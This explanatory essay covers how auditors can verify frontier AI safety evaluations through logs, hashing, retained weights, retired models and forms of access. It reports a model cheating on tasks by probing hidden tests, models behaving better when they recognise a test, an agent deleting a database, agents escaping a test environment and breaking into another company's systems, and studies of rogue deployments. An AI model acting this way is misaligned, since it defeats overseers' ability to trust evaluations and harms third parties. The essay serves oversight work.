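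Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task within the rules, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempt assumes that the remaining attempts are typical. In this case, discarding left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This helps explain why the upper end of the confidence interval was 11,400 hours, compared with 40 hours under the standard rule. The resulting estimate, above 270 hours, was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

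METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. An auditor might want to check whether the instructions clearly ruled this out, or to rescore the attempts under a fourth rule that counts an attempt as a success if the model had solved the task honestly before it cheated. For either, the auditor would need the task text, the transcripts and METR's label for each attempt. The three published totals aren't enough, although they show that the choice of rule affects the result more than ordinary sampling error does.

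An auditor might also want the draft the evaluator submitted for the developer's approval. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. If the evaluator kept the submitted draft and a record of the changes the developer requested, a later auditor could check such an account.

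### What hashes, timestamps and registration can prove

A developer that expects criticism has an incentive to alter its records to look better, and hashing lets an auditor detect such changes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice produce a different file with the same hash. An evaluator can publish the hash of a set of transcripts on the day of the test and keep the transcripts private. An auditor who receives the transcripts a year later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to see whether anyone has altered them since.

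The date needs protection too, because otherwise the developer could edit the file, calculate a new hash and claim it was the original. An evaluator can prevent this by sending the hash to an outside timestamping service or a public register. For a log that grows over time, the software can include the hash of each entry in the next one. Anybody who changes or deletes an earlier entry then has to recalculate every hash that follows, and the result will no longer match a hash that outsiders already hold. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) cites research that found such precautions to be rare in the logs of AI agents.

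Before the first run, the evaluator can also register the plan by depositing a dated document that lists the tasks, the number of attempts, the grading rule, the grounds for excluding a run and the threshold. In the 300-attempt example, a registered rule to drop any task whose server fails a health check would let the auditor confirm that the evaluators excluded the six tasks for that reason. Kaur compares AI evaluation to medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement for pre-registered trials large enough to detect the effect in question.

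None of this shows that a record is true. If a grader enters 0 for an attempt that succeeded, the hash preserves the mistake. If someone runs a test without logging it, the chain of hashes has no gap. A developer can register five private plans and reveal only the one that gave a good result, so a register should be public or at least disclose how many plans each developer has deposited. The hash of a weights file proves only which file the developer hashed, and the server may have run a different one.

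To test whether a record is accurate, an auditor needs evidence that the record's owner doesn't control, such as a copy kept by another organisation. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface to OpenAI's servers, so both organisations could have logged the same requests and answers, and an auditor could compare the two logs. Rerunning the test gives stronger evidence, if the model is available.

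### When the logs exist but don't answer the question

The independent researcher Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a system with logs must be auditable. People see that a log or ledger exists and conclude that the evidence inside is sufficient. One of his examples is a firewall between an AI agent and its tools, whose log records only the firewall's own decisions, such as permitting a command. If the command destroyed data, a reader naturally takes the log to cover the destruction, but the firewall has no information about what happened in the target system.

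He also discusses a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. The deletion is documented, but no single record shows which rules had authorised such an action. Solozobov's earlier *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compared six formats in which vendors record what agents do. All six produce traces, but he could recover the policy behind a decision only in the formats from Amazon's Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI. The other three, including Anthropic's, lacked the necessary field. The comparison used one example per case and a single annotator, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

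His metric for safety evaluations tries to measure the gaps. It starts from a claim about a decision that an agent took during a test and asks what an auditor would need to reconstruct that decision. He sorts the answer into eight property classes:

- the actions that the agent took
- the permission under which it acted
- what the monitor, a system that watches for misbehaviour, could see
- the version of the policy in force
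- which agent, step or person was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is sufficient for the particular claim
- whether the trace would reveal that the agent knew it was in a test

Each class has a list of required items, and its score is the share of those items that the log contains and ties to the decision. For permission, the items are the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the person or body on whose authority it was given. A log with only the action and the verdict scores 0.5 for permission. The main overall score is the lowest score among the classes the claim needs. If a company claims its monitor would have caught an attack, the required items for the monitor are the type of view it had, the exact content it saw and the score or verdict it gave. If the company kept only the verdict, the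 overall score can't be higher than one third, however complete the rest of the log is.

Solozobov's released software is simpler than this design. It runs twelve checks, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages them. He applied it to four inputs. Two public traces, one from a coding agent and one from a web-research agent, both scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, UK AISI's open testing software, scored 0.667, although it came from a run with a mock model. A fourth trace, which he built by hand to include as much evidence as possible, scored 0.833. None of the four met the preconditions for replay, even though the software checks only some of the six that the design calls for. For instance, it doesn't check whether anyone recorded the random seed or a way to recreate the test environment.

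The two traces with identical scores have different gaps. The coding trace doesn't identify a scorer, and the web-research trace lacks a complete record of messages and tool calls. An auditor couldn't use the coding trace to challenge the grading, so the list of gaps is more useful than the average.

The numbers don't measure how well AI companies keep records. They come from a preprint by one author, Solozobov, who scored existing traces and ran no new models. None of the inputs came from a frontier developer's pre-deployment evaluation, and the donors of the public traces never offered them as evidence for a release. Two of the twelve checks give credit for information that the person running the software supplies or that the software writes itself. Solozobov chose the required items and acknowledges that nobody has validated them.

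He also stresses that a claim can be reconstructable and false. His hand-built trace, for example, was the only one of the four that fully identified the model, and only because he had typed in a fingerprint. The check for a fingerprint therefore passed, although there was no model behind it.

### Eleven months without flags at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic described a gap in its own records in its second Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes at length. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors hold conversations with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

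The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic writes that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor would therefore have found no warnings from these platforms, whether or not every contractor had behaved properly.

Anthropic could investigate because it still had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message a person had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

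The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. It corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the report, also links the changed rating for chemical and biological weapons to the discovery.

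The reconstruction was successful but incomplete. According to The Next Web, staff read conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged. Its account doesn't mention a sample of unflagged conversations, which would be needed to estimate how many Sonnet 5 missed. That sample would have to be very large. If staff read 300 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and found no misses, the upper bound on the rate of misses would still be about 1%, and 1% of 133 million is 1.3 million exchanges. However, as long as Anthropic keeps the transcripts, someone else can run a different grader over them.

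The February assessment did not consider the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. An auditor who received every document behind it would have found a consistent set of records with no sign of this omission. To notice it, the auditor would have had to compare the assessment with a list of all the places where people could use the models.

### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Most outsiders see only a published summary, so its format determines how much they can reconstruct. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. On the card, evaluators report who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the result. They should also justify these choices, state their assumptions and limits, and specify what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial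 further training of the model.

The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored often gave little detail on such matters. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Twelve stated assumptions, and 18 gave justifications or limitations. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report can get full marks for the item on outside review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why.

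Evaluation cards start from reported scores. Ghosh and colleagues use software to collect the scores that developers and others have published and to trace each one to what it measured. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that benchmark. The software also flags missing settings, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

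By June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce a result was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same test, developers had recorded none of these settings and outside parties had recorded 16.6% of them. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported results for the same combination, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the model, the method or an error.

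Software can produce an evaluation card without the developer's help, and the card can reveal that the developer didn't report the temperature. But the software can't recover unpublished information, and Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave it to other systems, such as preregistration, to record commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes during a run. An audit card can cover the evaluator's pay and access, but only if someone who knows these details agrees to record them. The six features of an audit card don't include the deployment decision, so an auditor with both cards might still not know when the developer set its threshold or why it deployed the system.

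### How much should a developer keep?

Storing all the text costs little. If an exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, all 133 million of Anthropic's would take up about 1.3 terabytes, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Copies of test environments take more space, and storing the weights needed for a later replay is a separate problem. Reading the records is harder than storing them. At one minute per exchange, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 1,200 years to read them all. Developers will therefore use models to search their records, and auditors will have to check how well those models search.

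Anthropic's experience is a strong argument against keeping only the conversations that a classifier flags, even though doing so could save a developer money. The system that should have flagged conversations was off, so this rule would have left none for Sonnet 5 to read. Keeping a random sample is better because it doesn't depend on the classifier, but it will usually miss rare events. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores, settings and reasons for exclusion for every run, and full transcripts for any test that could affect a deployment decision.

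Privacy is a more serious objection than storage. Transcripts may contain personal details about contractors or volunteers, and some evaluators don't want to be publicly identified. Staufer and colleagues suggest reporting evaluators' backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate. In transcripts, a developer can replace each name with a consistent code, so an auditor can still see that ten suspicious conversations came from one account. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it, because some personal information will remain in what people wrote.

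When a test involves hazardous content, the most informative transcripts are also the most dangerous to keep. The transcript of a successful test of biological capabilities may contain instructions that nobody should publish, and an archive of such transcripts could attract thieves. Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it could increase misuse, or if it is commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit. It shows the removed text to an internal review team and makes it available to some external reviewers. It asks both groups to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

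Companies can still redact too much. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, but an outsider can't judge the one about the removed incident without seeing the incident.

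A developer can publish a redacted transcript together with the hash of the original. A reviewer with permission to see the original can then confirm that it is the same file and that the redactions removed only what the developer said they did. For very short records, the evaluator should add a random string before hashing. Without it, if the hidden entry is a score from 0 to 10, anyone can hash all eleven possibilities and see which one matches.

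Someone should check that the records a developer keeps are usable. The Regulatory Review's essay proposes a "proof drill", in which an organisation picks one recent case and tries to rebuild it from its records within a set time, such as 72 hours. For a pre-deployment evaluation, the reviewer might choose one attempt at one task and ask for the checkpoint, the prompt, the transcript, the grader's decision and the way the score entered the final judgement. A failed drill would show which record was missing, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. If the developer does the drill after the first day of testing, it can still correct its logging and repeat the affected runs before it decides whether to release the model.

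## What cannot be checked once the tested model is gone?

A transcript may show that a model spent two hours trying to break into a server and failed when its budget ran out. An auditor can establish from the transcript which tools the model used and how far it got, but would have to run the model again to find out whether it would have succeeded in four hours.

Statisticians call questions about what would have happened under other conditions counterfactual. Critics of an evaluation often raise them, because they may accept the evaluators' account of the test and still think it was the wrong test. Better logs don't help much with these questions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. California had companies report the miles they tested on public roads and each disengagement, when the automated driving stopped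 and a human took over. Even if every report is accurate, a company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one with better cars in a busy city. Neither company's log shows how its cars would have done on the other's routes.

### A condition for checking a claim later

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, a preprint from August 2026, set out when a reviewer can still check a claim about a past decision. They study models that help to approve or decline cases. Their condition, in simplified notation, is:

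V = R and (S or C or (M and P))

V means that the claim still has a basis that a reviewer can examine. The other letters stand for these conditions:

- R: the record is intact and comes from where its owner says it does
- S: the record contains the evidence that this kind of claim needs
- C: someone ran the relevant counterfactual test at the time and kept the results
- M: the reviewer can run the same model again under comparable conditions
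- P: the reviewer fixes the test before seeing its results

If a report claims that a model failed all ten attempts at a task, an intact log of those attempts satisfies R and S, so the claim can be checked whether or not the model still exists. The log can't show whether the model would also have failed with twice the budget, because it contains nothing about a larger budget. If the evaluators tried a larger budget and kept the results, C holds. Otherwise, the claim about the larger budget can be checked only if M holds. If the model is gone too, Ku and Siddiqui want the reviewer to state that nobody can answer the question, rather than quietly test a replacement and report the result as the original's.

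P prevents a reviewer from trying twenty variations and reporting only the one that makes the developer look bad. It doesn't require anyone to have thought of the question before deployment, so an auditor can design a new test years later, as long as the model is still available. The condition also doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

### How soon developers retire their models

Siddiqui collected 22 model retirements at three providers. The time from release to retirement ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, with a median of 16.45, and was less than two years in 17 cases. The list is incomplete, two of its dates were only planned, and the release dates may differ from the day a particular service first offered the model. Still, the developers' schedules look similar. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after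 12 months and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement after 14, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

Retiring a model usually means that the company stops offering access to it, though the company may well keep the weights. The retirement date can also vary by host. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own platforms in February 2026, but Google Cloud had set a later date for its copy. An auditor who has missed one deadline can therefore check other hosts, although these may use different filters and settings.

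Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, but may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Sixty days could be enough to rerun a benchmark, but it's a short time to discover a problem in an old evaluation, negotiate access and design a new test.

A request to a retired Claude model fails, so the auditor knows that something is wrong. Google, however, plans to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An old test script would then run without an error but return results from the wrong model.

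The available settings also change between models. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, so an auditor can't repeat an old temperature-zero test on them at that temperature.

### A replacement that reversed 19 of 50 decisions

If the old model is gone, the obvious substitute is the one its provider recommends. Ku and Siddiqui checked how closely such substitutes agreed with the originals, using answers Siddiqui had already collected from four models on Groq, a service that hosts other companies' models. Each model was asked three times, at temperature zero, whether to approve or decline each of the same 50 cases, and its most common answer counted as its decision.

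Groq recommends GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as one of the replacements for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases, or 38% (95% confidence interval 25.9% to 51.8%). Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved 6. In 18 of the 19 disagreements, Llama approved and GPT-OSS refused.

Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Across the four models there were 200 model-case pairs, each run three times, and the decision varied between runs in only four pairs. Noise would also probably have reversed decisions in both directions about equally often, but the replacement was stricter on these cases.

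The 38% is hard to generalise from, partly because it comes from only 50 cases of one kind. Siddiqui also hadn't designed the experiment to compare a model with its replacement. He first presented two other pairings as old and new versions, then corrected this because they were only larger and smaller related models. Ku later paired the models with Groq's recommended replacements. Llama could write at most 120 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-OSS could write 900 and had a reasoning setting switched on, so some of the reversals may come from the extra room for reasoning. Groq's other recommended replacement reversed 32 of 50 decisions, but the model it replaced had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

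Auditors could still check all four models because their weights are public. They could, for example, run Llama 3.3 elsewhere after Groq stops hosting it. The study shows that a recommended replacement can be a poor substitute, which is reason enough to test any replacement before relying on it as evidence.

### Retired graders and retired test subjects

This experiment did not include a safety test. Its closest counterpart in a pre-deployment evaluation is a model that grades attempts, which also sorts each case into one of a few categories. Suppose a developer graded last year's model with one grader and this year's with that grader's recommended replacement. If the new grader is stricter about what counts as a dangerous success, the new model may look safer than the old one even if the two behave the same way. The developer can guard against this by having both graders score the same few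 hundred transcripts before the old grader becomes unavailable.

Losing a grader is often less serious than it sounds, because an auditor who has the transcripts can score them again. An auditor who also has the original verdicts can estimate the old grader's errors without running it. These estimates matter most when the grader is better at judging one model than another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that if the grader's errors are equal for both models, they change only the size of the measured difference, but unequal errors can reverse its direction. For example, suppose an old model succeeds at 20% of dangerous tasks and a new one at 30%. If the grader recognises 90% of the old model's successes but only 50% of the new one's, it reports 18% and 15%, and the more dangerous model appears safer. Reviewers could discover this years later by reading a sample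 of transcripts from each model.

An auditor can't simply substitute another model for a retired one, because the evaluation was about the retired model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to customers who lose GPT-5. If GPT-6.1 Sol carries out an attack, that doesn't show that GPT-5 could have done so. If it fails, it may have refused rather than lacked the ability. A successor can sometimes provide indirect evidence. For instance, if it's clearly better at the kind of task being tested, doesn't refuse, and still fails after a serious attempt at elicitation, the older model would probably have failed too. The auditor can't assume that the successor is better at that task, because newer models aren't better at everything.

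### When a later method shows that the model could do it after all

Any finding that a model can't do something is provisional, as OpenAI acknowledged when it called its results for GPT-5.6 a lower bound. Better methods may be found after the evaluation. In 2022, for example, researchers found that large language models solved many more arithmetic word problems when asked to write out their reasoning first, with no change to the weights. Further training can have a similar effect.

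Suppose a model scored 40% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and somebody later invents a prompting method that raises the scores of comparable models by 5 to 20 points. With that method, the old model would probably have scored between 45% and 60%. An auditor who has only the records can't tell whether it would have crossed the threshold. With the checkpoint, the auditor could rerun the test using the new method. A score above 50% would show that the original conclusion was wrong, but a lower score wouldn't rule out that a better method could still raise the model above the threshold.

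Later audits also depend on which checkpoint survives. If a developer keeps only the released weights, and not a version without refusals like the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol, an auditor first has to train the refusals out. That produces a different model from the one the evaluators tested, so a failure could be a side effect of the extra training.

Nobody can use a retired hosted model to do harm if its weights are neither public nor stolen, but the accuracy of its evaluation still matters because the same test may have cleared its successors. An auditor who finds that the test underestimated three old models by 15 points has good reason to doubt its result for the current one. If the purpose is to hold the developer to account, the auditor should judge the developer's methods separately from its conclusion, since a developer may have used the best methods available at the time and still been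 wrong about the model.

### Accurate transcripts of a model that knew it was in a test

An auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by reading complete transcripts, because the transcripts record the same good behaviour that misled the evaluators. The auditor wants to know whether the model would have behaved as well in ordinary use, which is another counterfactual question.

Records can provide clues about whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. Suppose 160 of 1,000 transcripts contain a remark about being in a test, and the model broke a rule in one of those 160 and in 42 of the other 840. The rates are 0.6% and 5%, which suggests that the model behaved better when it recognised the test. However, the tasks that prompted remarks may have given the model less reason to break the rule. The model may also have recognised the test in many of the other 840 without writing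 anything about it.

The remarks are weak evidence too. In Siddiqui's data, the wording of a model's stated reasons varied between identical runs in 40 of 100 model-case pairs for the Llama models and in 24 of 100 for the GPT-OSS models, although the decision varied in only two of 100 for each family. Different words can express the same reason, so these counts overstate how often the reasons changed. But Ku and Siddiqui sensibly treat a generated explanation as something the model wrote during the event, without assuming that it describes the cause of the decision.

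To separate the explanations, researchers need to experiment on the same checkpoint. They can remove the cues that revealed the test from the 160 tasks and compare the model's behaviour on the original and edited versions. With access to the weights, they can also look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. These methods may not work, because the model may detect cues that the researchers missed. Without the checkpoint, researchers can't try them or any method invented later.

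### Outcomes that never happen

If a developer holds back a system because of a bad test result, the events that would show whether the result was right never happen. Observers see the same outcome whether the decision prevented a disaster, such as the system helping someone build a weapon, or wasted a harmless and useful product.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, analyses a milder version of this problem in ordinary software. A team tests a change offline, then ships it, drops it or runs an A/B test, which compares the old and new versions on randomly chosen users. To know whether the offline test predicts real results, the team needs past changes with both a test score and a known outcome. Once it ships or drops changes on the test score alone, it learns outcomes only for the changes it still A/B tests. The offline test could stop predicting results for the rest, and the team's data might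 not show it. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes the team would otherwise have shipped and, if necessary, of those it would have dropped.

The diagnosis applies to frontier AI, but the remedy mostly doesn't. No responsible developer would release a random share of the models it considers too dangerous. Schultzberg's worked example also assumes records of 200 past changes, while a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, each with different safeguards. Even plentiful data may not be enough. On 183 changes from a public archive of A/B tests by the media site Upworthy, he found only a weak relationship between offline scores and real results, and his illustrative rule sent all 183 to a live test.

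A developer that decides not to release a model can still collect some indirect evidence about whether the decision was too cautious. It can give vetted users access to the model, or run a controlled study in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help. Another company may also release a model of similar ability, which provides a rough comparison. The first two methods require the checkpoint, so a developer that deletes it loses the best ways to find out whether it was too cautious.

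The missing outcomes may also bias later decisions. A company that holds a model back can see the revenue it loses but not any accident it prevented. After a few such decisions, a sound test may seem to lose money for no benefit, and nobody will have the data to defend it.

### What preservation can and can't save

| What survives | What an auditor can still do | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|
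| Records only | Establish what happened and score old attempts again | Learn how the model would have behaved under untested conditions |
| Records and stored counterfactual tests | Answer the questions that evaluators foresaw | Answer new ones |
| Records and released weights | Try new prompts, tools and training | Replay tests of a version without refusals |
| Records, tested checkpoints and test environments | Replay the tests and change one condition at a time | Observe a release that never happened |

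Keeping the weights helps most with answering questions that nobody foresaw. It's also cheap compared with serving the model to the public, which constantly uses computing capacity. An auditor also needs the software that runs the weights, as well as the standing instructions and any filters that were part of the test. The archive has to stay secure for as long as it exists.

A company that keeps its own archive can still close, change its policy or refuse to open it. Siddiqui has argued for escrow, in which an independent body holds a copy and releases it under conditions agreed in advance. Escrow protects best against a developer that disappears or is reluctant to cooperate, but it creates a second target for thieves, and few independent bodies have the hardware to run a frontier model. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key so that no one could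 open it alone. If the developer keeps the whole key, the escrow holder can confirm that the file hasn't changed but can't run it without the developer's consent. The holder should also run a few of the original tests when the copy arrives, because otherwise it may discover years later that the file is incomplete.

Evaluators can answer some counterfactual questions before anyone asks them. Many are predictable, such as what the model would have done with more time, better tools, no refusals, fewer signs that it was in a test, or different instructions. For an evaluation with 300 attempts, testing these five changes one at a time brings the total to 1,800 attempts, and testing every combination brings it to 9,600. Evaluators also need to know how much the results vary when nothing changes. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that 30 identical repetitions with no deviations are still compatible with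 a deviation rate of about 11%, and that it takes 157 such repetitions to bring the upper bound on that rate below 2.4%. They assume that the repetitions are independent, which may not be true of hosted models.

The people who choose which tests to store may share the blind spots of the people who designed the evaluation, so a sceptical outsider should choose some of the tests. Ku and Siddiqui also want the stored package to list the questions that nobody tested, so that a later reader doesn't assume an untested question had a clean result.

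Frozen test environments are useful even without the old model. If an auditor has an exact copy of the server that a model was supposed to attack, a person or a newer model can show whether the task was solvable. But some environments, such as those that use the live internet, are hard to freeze, and old dates and software versions in a frozen copy may help a model recognise that it's in a test. The tools used to run tests can also be discontinued. OpenAI is closing its hosted service for running evaluations, including the graders, on 30 November 2026 and tells customers to move to other software. Anyone who stored tests there has to export them, and small differences in the new software may affect the scores.

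### May auditors use the models that developers keep?

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise to preserve models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from November 2025 onwards, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

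Anthropic's reasons for preserving models include research on past models, users' attachment to them, the models' possible welfare and the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid replacement. Anthropic doesn't mention auditors. The wording also doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that existed only for testing, or a model that the company held back before using it much internally, though an auditor would often want these. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and outsiders might most need the evidence after that.

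A developer can keep a retired model without letting outsiders use it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Its one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and others can request API access. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally, so an auditor may well get access. But it doesn't promise to do the same for every later model, and ordinary access doesn't include the weights.

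OpenAI doesn't mention preserving weights in its deprecation schedule. It does say that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown. An auditor with enough money could ask for this, but OpenAI can decline.

Some users want OpenAI to go further. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October one campaigner asked the company to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to publish GPT-4o's weights, but not the training data or internal tools. The campaigners mostly miss talking to the model, but publishing the weights would also let any auditor with the hardware test it without OpenAI's permission. Publication can't be undone, so for a model with dangerous abilities the risk would outweigh this benefit.

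A developer could give auditors what they need without publishing the tested checkpoints. It could keep them offline, load one onto its own servers for a week when an auditor has a specific question, and then shut it down again. Neither Anthropic's commitments nor OpenAI's schedule offers auditors this kind of access.

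## Who is allowed to see the evidence?

Developers hold most of the transcripts, checkpoints and internal documents that an audit needs, and they decide who sees them unless a law requires disclosure. The access they offer outsiders ranges from reading a public report to working on site at the company's office.

### Six forms of access

| Form of access | What an auditor can establish | What remains out of reach |
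|---|---|---|
| Public report | What the developer claims, and whether the claims fit together | Whether the claims match the underlying results |
| Query access to the model | How the model behaves now, with whatever filters the developer leaves on | What happened in the original tests |
| Unredacted report | Whether the redactions hide anything that weakens the argument | Evidence that the developer never put in the report |
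| Transcripts and raw reasoning | What the model did in each attempt, and whether the grader scored it correctly | Runs that the developer didn't hand over |
| Staff interviews | Why people excluded a run or accepted a risk, and which records exist | Whether their memories are accurate |
| Work inside the company | Whether the evidence is complete, by looking for things nobody mentioned | Anything the auditor has no time or permission to examine |

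Raw reasoning is the text a model writes on an internal scratchpad while working through a problem. An auditor can search it for signs that the model recognised a test or planned to cheat, although the text may not describe what caused the behaviour.

An auditor doesn't always learn more from the forms further down the table. A customer who gets a dangerous answer despite the filters has disproved the claim that the filters block dangerous requests, while a reviewer with the unredacted report may only learn why the developer believed that claim. The forms work best together. For example, an engineer may mention a test run that appears in no document, and an auditor inside the company can then look for its transcript.

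Customers can query a model without special permission, but their contract may forbid the evaluation they want to run. Oracle's database licences, for example, have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's consent. Under such a term, a customer who finds a mistake can't publish it without permission. If an AI company bans users from bypassing its safeguards, it also bans the most direct test of those safeguards, and it can close the account of anyone who tries. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith researchers and for auditors who follow established best practices.

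Lack of time can restrict an auditor as much as lack of permission, since an auditor who is allowed to read everything may still have to depend on a poor summary. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated, spending two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

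### What each level of assurance can support

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor verified and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They might conclude that the version of a model that the company supplied failed a set of tests. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. They could assess, for instance, whether the company monitors its internal use of AI as it claims to. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

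At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Auditors with limited access can often show that an evaluation was wrong, but can rarely confirm that it was right. Until AAL-4 is feasible, a clean result therefore depends on the company's honesty. A bad result depends on it much less, because an auditor who finds that a developer miscounted its successes can report this without first ruling out deception elsewhere.

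Under the proposal, auditors should also choose their own measures and disclose their financial ties with the company. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The proposal's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models. All three organizations would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also have direct experience of how developers restrict access.

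### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

An auditor can have deep access to a company and still have little power to hold it to account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

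METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report it then wrote. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol that summer.

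METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company began the exercise and left. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, a report on those that stay makes the industry look safer than it is.

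The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR adds that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its judgements. It contested relatively few redactions because it set a high bar for objecting. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is ordinary editing and would bias the report only if METR required less evidence for flattering ones, but readers can't check whether it did. The lack of comparisons is a clearer problem, because readers can't easily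 find out which company had the weakest monitoring.

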